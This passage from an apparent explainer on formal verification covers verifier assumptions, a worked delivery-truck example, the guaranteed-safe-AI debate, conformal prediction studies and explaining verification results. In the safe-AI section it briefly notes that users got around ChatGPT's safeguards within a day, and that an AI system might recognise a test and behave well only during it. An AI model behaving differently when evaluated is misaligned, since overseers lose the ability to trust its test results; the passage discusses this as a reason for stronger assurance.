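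Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding error can defeat verification in practice. They developed an efficient way to find inputs that break the robustness claims of a *complete* verifier, one that can in principle settle every question. They also designed networks that made another, incomplete verifier give wrong results. They propose that verifiers either model the rounding accurately or allow for more of it than can occur. A margin of one millimetre would be more than enough for the truck's monitor, which compares distances in metres.

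Assumptions about hardware are harder to remove. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the central program that keeps other programs from interfering with each other. Its developers have proved it correct down to its C code and, for some processors, down to the binary code that the machine runs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind those proofs.

| Assumption | Extent or condition |
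|---|---|
| The hand-written assembly code is correct | About 340 lines for ARM processors |
| The start-up code is correct | About 1,200 lines |
| The hardware works | It meets its specification, is free of tampering and stays within its operating conditions |
| Caches and address tables do not alter the kernel's behaviour | The assembly code has to manage them correctly |
| Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs | The developers proved conditions for this, but could have missed one |
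| No device overwrites the kernel's memory directly | Engineers have to verify the drivers of any device that could |
| The hardware model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | False, because it omits timing |

The last assumption applies only to the proof that secrets do not leak. The developers acknowledge that it is false, so the proof does not cover an attacker who works out a secret from how long an operation takes.

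Such a list is useful because a reviewer can check 340 lines of assembly code very carefully, which would be hard to do for a whole operating system. On some processors the compiler is no longer on the list, because a separate tool verifies its output. The developers also assume that their proof checker works, but they consider the items in the table much more likely to cause trouble. Other projects may have less reliable tools. Two of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found could make IronFleet's tools report an incorrect program as verified.

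### Conditions that change after the proof

The depot's truck has a sound proof for dry days. Suppose that in rain the chance of passing a junction on each attempt falls to 0.86, the chance of waiting stays at 0.08, and the chance of getting stuck rises to 0.06. Then

*x* = 0.86 / 0.92 ≈ 0.935,

and the chance of delivering is *x*³, or about 0.817. A dispatch now loses about 0.83 on average, so the truck should stay in. The proof contains no mistake. The modelled truck still delivers with probability 0.936, but the model no longer describes the road outside the depot.

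The proof's conclusion can still hold if the probabilities change somewhat. If the chance of waiting stays the same, the chance of delivering remains above 0.9 until the chance of getting stuck reaches about 0.032. An engineer could calculate that limit in advance and tell the supervisor.

Some changes build up slowly. A short trial of Verdi would probably have missed three failures that occurred only after a server had missed many requests while offline. When a server came back after missing about 200 requests, it asked for them and received them in one large message, which crashed it. The developers enlarged the space for incoming messages, but after about 2,500 missed requests the message was too large to send. Once that was fixed, Fonseca and colleagues found that more than 500,000 missed requests would trigger the memory failure described above and crash the server that was asked to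 supply them.

The system's own presence may also change the conditions it operates in. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them. A car that has driven a million miles without a safety driver stepping in might then be less safe, even though the car is the same. The researchers recommend assuming that conditions will shift.

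The depot could deal with rain in two ways. It could keep the dry-weather model and check each morning whether it applies; a rain gauge might be enough. Or the engineer could model the chance of getting stuck as anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06 and require the specification to hold throughout that range. The worst case is then 0.817, so the proof fails and the truck never leaves. That is safe, but the depot gives up an average gain of 0.36 on every dry day.

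### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees like the truck's for much more capable AI systems, including ones that act among people or in biology laboratories. Dalrymple and colleagues propose requiring developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to provide a quantitative guarantee with three components: a *world model*, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The truck's proof has the same components. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the stronger claim that provable safety is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence, and that advanced AI would soon make the proofs technically feasible.

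Dalrymple and colleagues base much of their case on the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests are weaker still when an adversary is searching for an input that nobody tested, or when an AI system can recognise a test and behave well during it. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridges still fail, so the example supports a calculated bound on risk better than it supports certainty. Their definition of a guarantee accepts such bounds, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro promise "provably safe systems" in their title.

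In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, supports formal verification as one of several safety methods but thinks that some papers promise far too much. The speaker objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is much too large to verify. This is a serious obstacle to proving things about the model itself, but it matters less if a monitor verifies each proposed action before it takes effect, as the truck's monitor does. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this approach.

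The speaker's next objection is harder to answer: a world model does not solve the problem of safety, because somebody still has to show that it matches the real world closely enough. The speaker would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. The main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which the speaker compares to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, conceding in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics could not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation. A proof about a synthesis machine would also cover only machines built as the proof describes, so somebody would have to inspect them.

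Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first of their three replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens when the model is unreliable. This is right, but somebody has to estimate the uncertainty, and the estimate can be wrong too.

Their second reply is that an AI system can seriously threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. But a plan has to work in only one course of events, while a safety proof has to cover all of them. The system's knowledge might also be stored in its parameters in a form nobody could check.

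Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is their strongest argument, and the seL4 list shows the benefit. The argument supports using proofs to expose assumptions, but it gives no reason to think the assumptions are true.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can build a model of people or living cells that is both accurate and open to inspection. Dalrymple and colleagues accept there may be a trade-off between the two. For people, they suggest a model that allows a whole range of behaviour and a proof that the system is safe whatever anyone does within that range. The truck example shows the drawback of this approach. If the range is wide enough to include everything people might do, the only system that can be proved safe may be one that does very little.

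Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the difficulty is fundamental, and reports a proof, in ongoing work, that even simplified forms of what the paper calls semantic self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. That result concerns the worst case, and checkers often do much better on the cases engineers care about, as the neural network competition showed. But a faster checker would not correct a false model, so the doubts about biology remain.

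The research programmes have meanwhile moved towards software. Dalrymple launched one of the largest, Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, originally to provide assurance for machines controlled by software. ARIA (2025) reported in November that it had stopped selecting a team for the programme's second technical area and would widen the first into a set of tools for mathematical assurance, including the verification of software and hardware. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes open-source tools with which large numbers of AI agents would produce formally verified work. Since May 2026, the programme has concentrated on these tools and on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change to rapid progress in AI rather than to the critics' objections. The programme now works in a field where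 the model can match the real system much more closely than in biology.

Tegmark (2025) takes a similar direction in *Provably Safe AI*, which presents "vericoding": an AI system writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. Vericoding succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language built for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark's team is applying the method to the messaging app Signal.

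## From proof to a degree of confidence

The depot's engineer has calculated two figures for the same truck. It delivers with probability 0.936 on a dry road and 0.817 in rain. The supervisor, who should dispatch it only if its chance is above 0.9, cannot use either figure without some idea of which model applies today. Suppose the forecast gives an 80% chance of a dry road. The chance of delivery is then

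0.8 × 0.936 + 0.2 × 0.817 ≈ 0.91,

which is just above the line, and a dispatch gains about 0.12 on average. If the chance of a dry road is only 50%, the chance of delivery drops to about 0.88 and the truck should stay in. The break-even point is a chance of about 0.70, so a supervisor who is confident that the true figure is well above 0.70 does not need to know it exactly. A rain gauge that settled the question before each departure would still be worth having. The truck would go out only on dry days, and the average gain would rise from 0.12 to 0.29 a day.

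This sum is correct only if one of the two models is right. Both could be wrong, perhaps because a software update has changed how the truck handles junctions. If the supervisor cautiously assumes that the truck would then fail, a 1.4% chance that both are wrong is enough to bring the total below 0.9. That chance has to come from a judgement about how well the engineers built, proved and tested the truck, since a weather forecast can't supply it.

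### The chance that software is free of faults

Engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. As Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, the main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code was entirely correct. Instead, the system was required to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and its designers might have claimed that it had no design faults at all. A regulator could reasonably be uncertain of that claim and still think it very likely to be true. Littlewood proposed assigning a probability to the backup having no design faults.

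Littlewood and Rushby call a system *perfect* if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. A program that meets a mistaken specification is correct but may not be perfect. Since a perfect system never fails, the chance of failure on the next demand is

P(fails) = P(faulty) × P(fails if faulty).

Suppose an assessor thinks there is at most a 1 in 100 chance that the truck's monitor has a fault, and that a faulty monitor would miss at most 1 obstacle in 50. The chance that it misses the next obstacle is then at most 1 in 5,000. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, uses this kind of calculation to connect proofs to the failure rates that regulators ask for, because a proof is evidence about whether the monitor has a fault. An assessor who doesn't know how often a faulty monitor would miss obstacles can assume that it misses all of them, which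 gives a very cautious bound. According to Rushby (2010), in *What Does V&V Achieve?*, engineers conventionally assume that the software is faulty and estimate how often it fails. A proof then does not lower their estimate.

The argument is especially useful when one system backs up another, as the monitor backs up the truck's neural network. As with the two sensors in fog, an engineer cannot simply multiply the two failure rates, because the failures may not be independent. Littlewood and Rushby get around this by asking whether the backup *has a fault*, not whether it fails on a given demand. The monitor either has a fault or does not, whichever obstacle comes next. Both systems can fail together only if the network fails and the monitor is faulty, so

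P(both fail) ≤ P(network fails) × P(monitor faulty).

If each of these probabilities is 1 in 1,000, the chance that both systems fail on the next obstacle is at most one in a million.

This result treats the two probabilities as known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them and may be wrong about both for the same reason. Suppose the assessor thinks there is an even chance that the developers misunderstood the hazard. If they did, both probabilities are 1 in 100; if not, both are zero. Each averages 1 in 200, and multiplying the averages gives 1 in 40,000. The correct answer is half of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is twice as high. In follow-up work, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) distinguish this dependence between beliefs from the dependence between failures, which the formula deals with.

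A figure for P(faulty) is also hard to justify. Rushby considers three ways a proof can mislead. He worries most about mistakes in formalizing the requirements and assumptions, then about gaps between what the proof covers and what runs, and much less about faulty proof tools. He thinks that with enough care an assessor could put the probability of each of the first two at around 1 in 10,000 and the last at 1 in 100,000, for a total of about 1 in 5,000.

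These figures rest largely on personal experience. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in verified server software, most of them in code that the proofs did not cover, which gives some reason to doubt the figures. But that software was much more complicated than the small monitors Rushby has in mind. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating record of earlier, similar systems, which would at least base the figure on observation.

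### What testing can and cannot add

Suppose the depot tries to show by testing alone that the monitor misses fewer than 1 obstacle in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* trials without a miss would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 0.05 when *n* is about 3,000. So 3,000 trials without a miss support the claim at 95% confidence, meaning that a monitor with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that this monitor is good enough is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the engineers knew beforehand.

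Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, and Rushby puts the practical limit of such testing at around that level. Airliners must meet a much stricter standard of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that testing for this would take around 115,000 years. The tests must also resemble real use, with each kind of obstacle appearing as often as it does on the road.

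Even the depot's modest threshold is hard to confirm by testing. A run of 29 deliveries without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the truck's chance of success is above 0.9. But a truck whose true chance is 0.936 would complete such a run only about one time in seven, so the depot would probably need a longer trial that allowed for some failures.

Proof and testing work better together. Suppose the proof makes the engineer 95% confident that the monitor has no faults, and the monitor then handles 1,000 obstacles without a miss. If a fault remains and makes the monitor miss a proportion *p* of obstacles, the chance of a miss on the next one is

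0.05 × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × *p* / [0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰].

The worst case is a *p* of about 1 in 1,000, because a fault that shows up much more often would probably have appeared in the tests, and one that shows up much less often will probably not appear next time. Even then, the chance of a miss is only about 1 in 50,000. If the engineer had started with 50% confidence instead of 95%, the worst case would be about 1 in 3,600, so the answer depends heavily on how much confidence the proof deserves.

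Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb based on the same kind of reasoning. After *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* such hours is about even. With 95% prior confidence that the system has no faults, another 10*n* hours without failure becomes likely. They suggest that a manufacturer could use this to gain enough confidence for the first year of service, when few copies are in use, and then count that year's experience towards the next. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, points out that this exposes early users to greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the point but argue the approach is ethical as long as the initial risk is tolerable.

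### Assurance cases

Somebody has to defend that 95%, and others need to be able to challenge it. Engineers usually do this in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The truck's case might claim that it will not hit a stationary obstacle on the depot's routes. Three smaller claims would support this: the proof shows that the monitor brakes in time if the sensor and brakes behave as modelled, tests show that the brakes behave as modelled, and measurements show that the sensor never overstates a distance by more than the monitor allows for. If the brake tests are out of date, a reviewer can see that the main claim loses its support, even though the proof is still correct.

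One criticism of assurance cases is that they invite confirmation bias. The people who write them usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence in its favour and stop when they have enough. Bloomfield and Rushby try to counter this with a method called Assurance 2.0. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), reports that existing cases have served traditional safety-critical systems well but work poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. The method requires a search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it. For the truck, a defeater might be that the sensor tests all used clean lenses. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), the method also includes counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. This should make a one-sided case harder to write, although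 a team can still fail to think of a problem.

Another criticism is false precision. Suppose a case depends on ten claims and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 0.60. It is 0.95 if the claims are either all true or all false, and 0.50 if at most one can be false. The assessor could also split each claim in two and give each half 95%, which would lower the 0.60 to about 0.36 without any change in the evidence.

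*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recounts the dispute over such calculations. Graydon and Holloway examined proposed methods for quantifying confidence and found that they can give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby replied that this criticism should not apply to their method, because it is conservative and assigns probabilities only after reviewers have judged the argument valid and sound. But they conceded that the absolute values it gives for higher-level claims mean little, and that people should use them only for comparison.

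That is a large concession for anyone in the supervisor's position. An engineer can compare figures to find which part of a case most needs work, but the supervisor needs an absolute value, to know whether the truck's chance is above 0.9. The break-even calculation makes this easier, because the supervisor can decide from a rough judgement if the chance that the dry-road model applies is far above or far below 0.70. If it seems close to 0.70, an assurance case cannot settle the question.

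### A statistical guarantee that users can see

Some components, probably including the truck's sign recogniser, have neither a proof nor a design that anyone can inspect. *Conformal prediction* offers a different kind of guarantee for these components. It turns a model's single answer into a set of answers, and the sets will contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Designers can show users these sets directly.

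An engineer builds the sets using a trained model and some labelled examples that the model has not seen, say 99 photographs of signs. Each photograph's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a high score means the model did badly. The engineer takes the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the set for a new photograph contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. For example, if the model gives 0.55 to "stop", 0.35 to "give way" and 0.10 to "no entry", the set is "stop or give way". If it gives 0.95 to "stop", the set contains only "stop".

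If the new photograph is of the same sort as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the correct label. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, but a poor model will produce large sets.

The 90% is an average over all photographs and over the random choice of the 99 examples. Suppose nine photographs in ten are taken in daylight, where the sets contain the right label 97% of the time, and one in ten is taken at dusk, where they contain it only 27% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.90, so the guarantee holds, but a driver who relied on it at dusk would be badly misled. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that even some researchers wrongly describe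 these guarantees as "personalized". Mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without further assumptions about the data. An engineer can guarantee coverage separately for groups chosen in advance, such as day and dusk, but this takes more data.

The method makes one assumption, *exchangeability*, which means that the new case and the earlier examples could have come in any order. A new camera or a foggy week can violate this assumption. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* tested the method on prostate biopsies. On 794 biopsies from the laboratory and scanner that had supplied the training data, the method reduced wrong cancer diagnoses from 14 to 1, partly by flagging 175 predictions as unreliable. It could also detect from only 49 samples that data came from a different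 scanner. A developer could run a similar check before relying on the guarantee in a new place.

### What people do with the sets

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 people. Each person either named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. The team matched the three-answer lists and the conformal sets so that both contained the right answer about equally often.

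People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three fixed answers on all three tasks, with p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008. On the emotion task, they averaged 59.1%, against 55.4%. Two possible reasons are that the length of a conformal set shows how unsure the model is, and that the sets were shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers. When the team repeated the emotion task with slightly longer sets, accuracy fell to 56.9%, so length evidently matters. The model on its own would have scored 67.2%, and on two of the three tasks it was more accurate than the people it was helping.

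The participants were also told how often the sets contained the right answer. Those told 94%, for instance, chose an answer from the set 95% of the time. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the size of the sets helps people see when to trust them. The close match between 94% and 95% is encouraging, but it is only an average, and people could choose answers outside the set at the right rate but in the wrong cases.

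The results were less favourable when people had more labels to choose from. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They added heavy blur, snow or frost to 12 of the 16 images, which broke the exchangeability assumption. Participants had either no help, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set with a nominal 95% guarantee. The top answers came with the model's confidence scores, but the sets did not.

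| Images | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted and hard, sets of about 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Corrupted and hard, sets of about 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |
| All images | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |

The sets helped most on hard, corrupted images where the model's top answers were usually wrong. But when the sets grew to about 91 labels, people did as well without help. On easy corrupted images, people with conformal sets were right about 80% of the time, compared with 90% for those who saw only the top answer. The sets for the hard corrupted images still contained the right label 90% of the time, even though the guarantee no longer applied. Zhang and colleagues recognise that the sets might do worse where coverage fails.

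Set size also affects who benefits. In three further experiments, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, found that conformal sets improved people's accuracy more for some groups in the data than for others. Guaranteeing the same coverage for every group, a common remedy, widened the gap. Groups that are harder to predict need larger sets to reach the same coverage, and larger sets help people less. The team recommends equalising set sizes across groups instead.

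A designer could go further and make people choose from the set. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, explain that this can raise average accuracy but also do harm, because someone who would have answered correctly alone cannot do so if the set omits the right answer. Their method lets the designer limit how often this happens, but with some loss of accuracy. Sets can also include too many answers. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that sets for cervical cell images reliably contained the true class but often added classes that the experts had thought unlikely.

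### What the guarantee does for a decision

Hullman and colleagues ask how somebody should use a conformal set to make a decision, and conclude that for most people there is no single right answer. Suppose the truck's display reads "road clear or flooded", with 95% coverage, and that the truck delivers only if the road is clear. If the chance of a clear road is 0.94, the supervisor should dispatch the truck. If it is 0.60, the truck should stay in. The display could be the same on both mornings, because a set does not show which of its members is more likely. A *calibrated* probability would be easier to use. If the truck delivers on 92% of the mornings when the display reads 0.92, the supervisor can compare that figure directly with 0.9. (This too can mislead a supervisor who knows something the model does not, such as that a crew dug up the road last night.)

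People who want to protect themselves against the worst case are an exception. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kiyani and others that such a person should treat the set as a list of everything that could happen, and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. If the set includes a flood, the depot's worst result is a loss of 9 if it sends the truck out and 0 if it keeps the truck in. The truck would stay in whenever "flooded" appeared on the display, even on mornings when the chance of a flood was 1%. This rule may suit a doctor ruling out a deadly disease, but it would cost the depot money.

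The supervisor could estimate a probability by keeping a log. If the display has read "clear or flooded" on 200 mornings and the road was clear on 188 of them, the chance of a clear road on the next such morning is about 0.94. Hullman and colleagues use a decision maker with this kind of knowledge as one of their benchmarks, but warn that the approach becomes unreliable as the number of labels grows. With two road conditions the display has three possible sets, but with ten it has 1,023, and most would come up too rarely for the supervisor to learn anything from the log.

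## Turning verification results into explanations

A probability can help a supervisor decide whether to send the truck out, but it doesn't explain why a task is impossible or what to change. Verification sometimes can. Israelsen and Ahmed point out that not everyone in the field realises that verification can produce soft assurances, and their main example is a system for instructing robots. Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013), in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, described how a person could give a robot instructions in ordinary English. Software turns the instructions into temporal logic and looks for a controller that satisfies them. If there is none, it explains which instructions are to blame. (The title is another of HAL 9000's lines, this time refusing an order.)

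An earlier version of the group's tools accepted only *structured English*, a fixed set of sentence patterns. That was easier than writing formulas, but users still had to understand much of the underlying logic.

### An instruction that succeeds

*Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, by Lignos, Raman and colleagues, describes the system in more detail. Given the instruction "Go to the hallway", the software first works out the grammar of the sentence and fills in the missing subject, the robot. It then looks up "go" in a database of verbs and finds that the verb needs a destination, here the hallway.

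Next it writes the formulas. Let *h* mean that the robot is in the hallway, and let *m* be a memory of having been there. Besides "always" (G) and "eventually" (F), the formulas use the operator X, which means "at the next step":

¬*m*

G [ X *m* ↔ (*m* ∨ X *h*) ]

G F *m*

The first line means that the robot starts with no memory of the hallway. The second means that the memory switches on when the robot enters the hallway and then stays on. The third sets the goal that the memory is always eventually on. The robot must visit the hallway at least once to satisfy this goal, and one visit is enough. "Go to the hallway" is written in this roundabout way because the software that builds the controller accepts only a restricted form of the logic, which it can process efficiently. "Patrol the hallway" has a simpler translation, G F *h*, which requires the robot to keep coming back.

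The software then searches for a controller that satisfies the formulas however the surroundings behave within the stated assumptions. It finds one for the hallway, and the robot sets off.

Throughout this process, the software keeps a record, called a *generation tree*, of which part of which sentence each formula came from. If the user asks the robot what it is doing, the software traces the robot's current goal back through the tree and answers, for example, "I'm currently trying to 'visit kitchen'."

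### Instructions that conflict

Suppose the user gives three instructions: don't go to the kitchen, visit the kitchen, and always keep the camera on. No controller can satisfy all three. If the software only reported failure, the user would have to find the reason, so it looks for a *minimal core*, a set of conflicting requirements that would stop conflicting if any one were removed.

One way to find the conflicting requirements is to remove each requirement in turn and check again. Without the ban on the kitchen, the robot can visit it, so the ban is part of the conflict and the software keeps it. The task is still impossible without the camera instruction, so the software discards that instruction. It then uses the generation tree to trace the remaining formulas back to the user's sentences, and the explanation lists the two about the kitchen.

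That conflict is easy to spot, but Lignos and colleagues also give a less obvious example from a small hospital. The robot must start in the central hall, avoid the lounge, always keep its camera on, and never use the camera in a restricted area, which means anywhere except the lounge, the closet and the kitchen. The explanation includes all four instructions. A person might well overlook the instruction to avoid the lounge, but without it the robot could escape the conflict by moving straight into the lounge as it switched the camera on.

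Other instructions conflict only in some circumstances. A robot can obey both "follow me" and "avoid the kitchen" until the person it is following enters the kitchen. The software demonstrates this with a game in which the user plays the robot and the software controls the surroundings. When the user tries to follow the person into the kitchen, the game blocks the move and shows the instruction that forbids it.

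The user could fix this by dropping the ban or by adding an assumption that the target never enters the kitchen. *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) presents a way for the robot to identify the assumptions it needs and repair the specification with the user in natural language. Any assumption added this way becomes a condition of the guarantee.

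Lignos and colleagues tested how well the system understood people. Fourteen participants played a video game in which they searched a building with a simulated robot and told it to defuse bombs, without being told which words the robot could recognize. The researchers set aside 69 of the 628 commands, such as orders to dance and messages with typing errors, and counted 526 of the remaining 559, or 94%, as understood. All the participants completed the task. When the software did not understand a command, its replies helped people rephrase. For example, the reply to "If there is a bomb, defuse it" identified "it" as the word the software had not understood.

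The 94% figure may be too high because the researchers labelled each command automatically from the system's own response, so a command that the software misread but carried out anyway could have counted as understood. The study also did not test whether the explanations of conflicts helped people resolve them or how the explanations affected trust.

### One result, opposite decisions

Israelsen and Ahmed find this work promising because it gives the user a reason when a task is impossible and a verified controller when it is possible. But the software generates its explanations by tracing formulas back to sentences, and they point out that this procedure doesn't account for how the wording will affect the user's trust or behaviour. For instance, a user who reads that the robot "cannot achieve" a goal might conclude that the robot is incompetent when the instructions are at fault.

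The truck example shows how much the wording can matter. On a dry road, the truck's chance of delivery is 0.936, so all three of these messages are true.

| Message on the display | Decision it could prompt |
|---|---|
| Verification passed: the chance of delivery is above the required 90% | Send the truck out |
| Verification failed: the chance of delivery is below the 95% target | Keep it in |
| The truck will probably get stuck at least once in its next 20 trips | Keep it in |

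The third message follows from the same figure, because the chance of 20 deliveries in a row is 0.936²⁰, or about 0.27. On a dry day the first message prompts the right decision, and either of the others could lead the depot to miss an average gain of 0.36. On a wet day the first message is the dangerous one, because it omits that the figure is for dry roads, and a supervisor who acts on it loses 0.83 on average.

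A better message would be: "On a dry road the truck delivers about 94 times in 100, and in rain about 82. Sending it out pays above 90." This contains what the supervisor needs for either kind of day. A generation tree could not produce it, because the costs and the weather are not in the instruction. Whether supervisors would actually decide better with it is a matter for experiment. (How people react to the bare word "proved" is a separate problem.)

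### Whether people can check a specification

Giving users the specification instead of an explanation would work only if they could understand it. Many researchers have assumed that they can. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic specifications are interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

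The three MIT Lincoln Laboratory researchers ran such a test with 62 adults, some from the general public and others from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification that the blue team's robots would follow. The specifications were in *signal temporal logic*, which adds time limits to "always" and "eventually". Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. If not, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy it or some plan could satisfy it and still lose.

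Each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for every correct answer. Some specifications appeared as formulas, some as indented English text, and some as decision trees, which are diagrams that branch at each condition.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to prefer the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle.

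People usually judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The truck's supervisor could easily do the same. Suppose the specification is "stay on the road for the first 10 minutes, and reach the customer within 20". The supervisor might picture a truck that drives there sensibly and approve the specification. But a truck that leaves the road after 12 minutes and crosses a field to reach the customer in time also satisfies it. To catch this, the supervisor has to look for a bad plan that the specification permits, and the wording doesn't prompt them to do so.

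Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (the correlation was 0.28). But the 13 who knew the field well were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A colleague's confident approval of a specification is therefore poor evidence that it is right.

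The study's task was new to everyone, including the experts, who do not usually check specifications by hand. Participants earned money for right answers but lost nothing for wrong ones, whereas a real mistake could wreck a robot. Siu and colleagues do not claim that people would do equally badly with real systems. But real specifications are usually much longer than the study's, which Siu told MIT News (2023) were at most a paragraph long. Siu thought researchers had confused having a precise meaning with being easy to understand.

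*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same short title as the first study, tested whether people could be taught to do better through active learning, a standard teaching method in which they work through material themselves. One group used active learning, a second also received feedback, and a third had neither. Accuracy averaged 65%, but the three groups did not differ significantly, so the teaching method does not explain why accuracy was higher than in the first study.

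People may do better when they judge only one run. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers decided whether a particular run satisfied a formula. Those participants were more often right, but they also already knew the logic and had only two answers to choose from. If the comparison holds, a counterexample, which is a single run, should be easier to use than a specification.

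### Explaining a counterexample to engineers

Raw counterexamples are hard to read. A model checker typically prints a list of states with the value of every variable that changed, and the engineer has to work out which change matters. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues studied this problem at the car-parts supplier Bosch in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023). They surveyed 41 Bosch engineers, all with some experience of formal methods, and 73% said that it was at least slightly hard to identify inconsistent specifications.

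The inconsistencies arise when engineers divide a system into components. Each component gets its own requirements, which together should guarantee the requirements of the whole system. If they do not, the model checker returns a counterexample. The team's software turns this into an explanation that names the components involved, states the conflicting requirements in near-English, marks the state where the error occurs, and gives the value a variable should have had. In a power steering system, for instance, the explanation marked a state where the main control channel was "passive" when it should have been "master".

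Thirteen engineers first diagnosed a fault in an airbag system from the raw output, and then one in a power steering system with the explanation.

| | Raw output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Found the output easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
| Identified all the inconsistent requirements | 4 | 9 |
| Gave a correct fix | 4 | 9 |
| Said it made them confident that they understood | 6 | 13 |

The improvement is large, and it is more impressive because the second system was harder. Kaleeswaran and colleagues had also highlighted the inconsistent requirements in the raw output to make the comparison fairer. But the study had no control group, and every participant saw the explanation second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers chose this design because they could not find enough engineers with the right background for a full experiment.

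In the last row, all 13 engineers said that they were more confident they understood the inconsistencies with the explanation, yet four of them had found only some of the inconsistent requirements. The explanation made people more accurate as well as more confident, but those four became overconfident. If a designer had measured only confidence, the explanation would have looked like a complete success.

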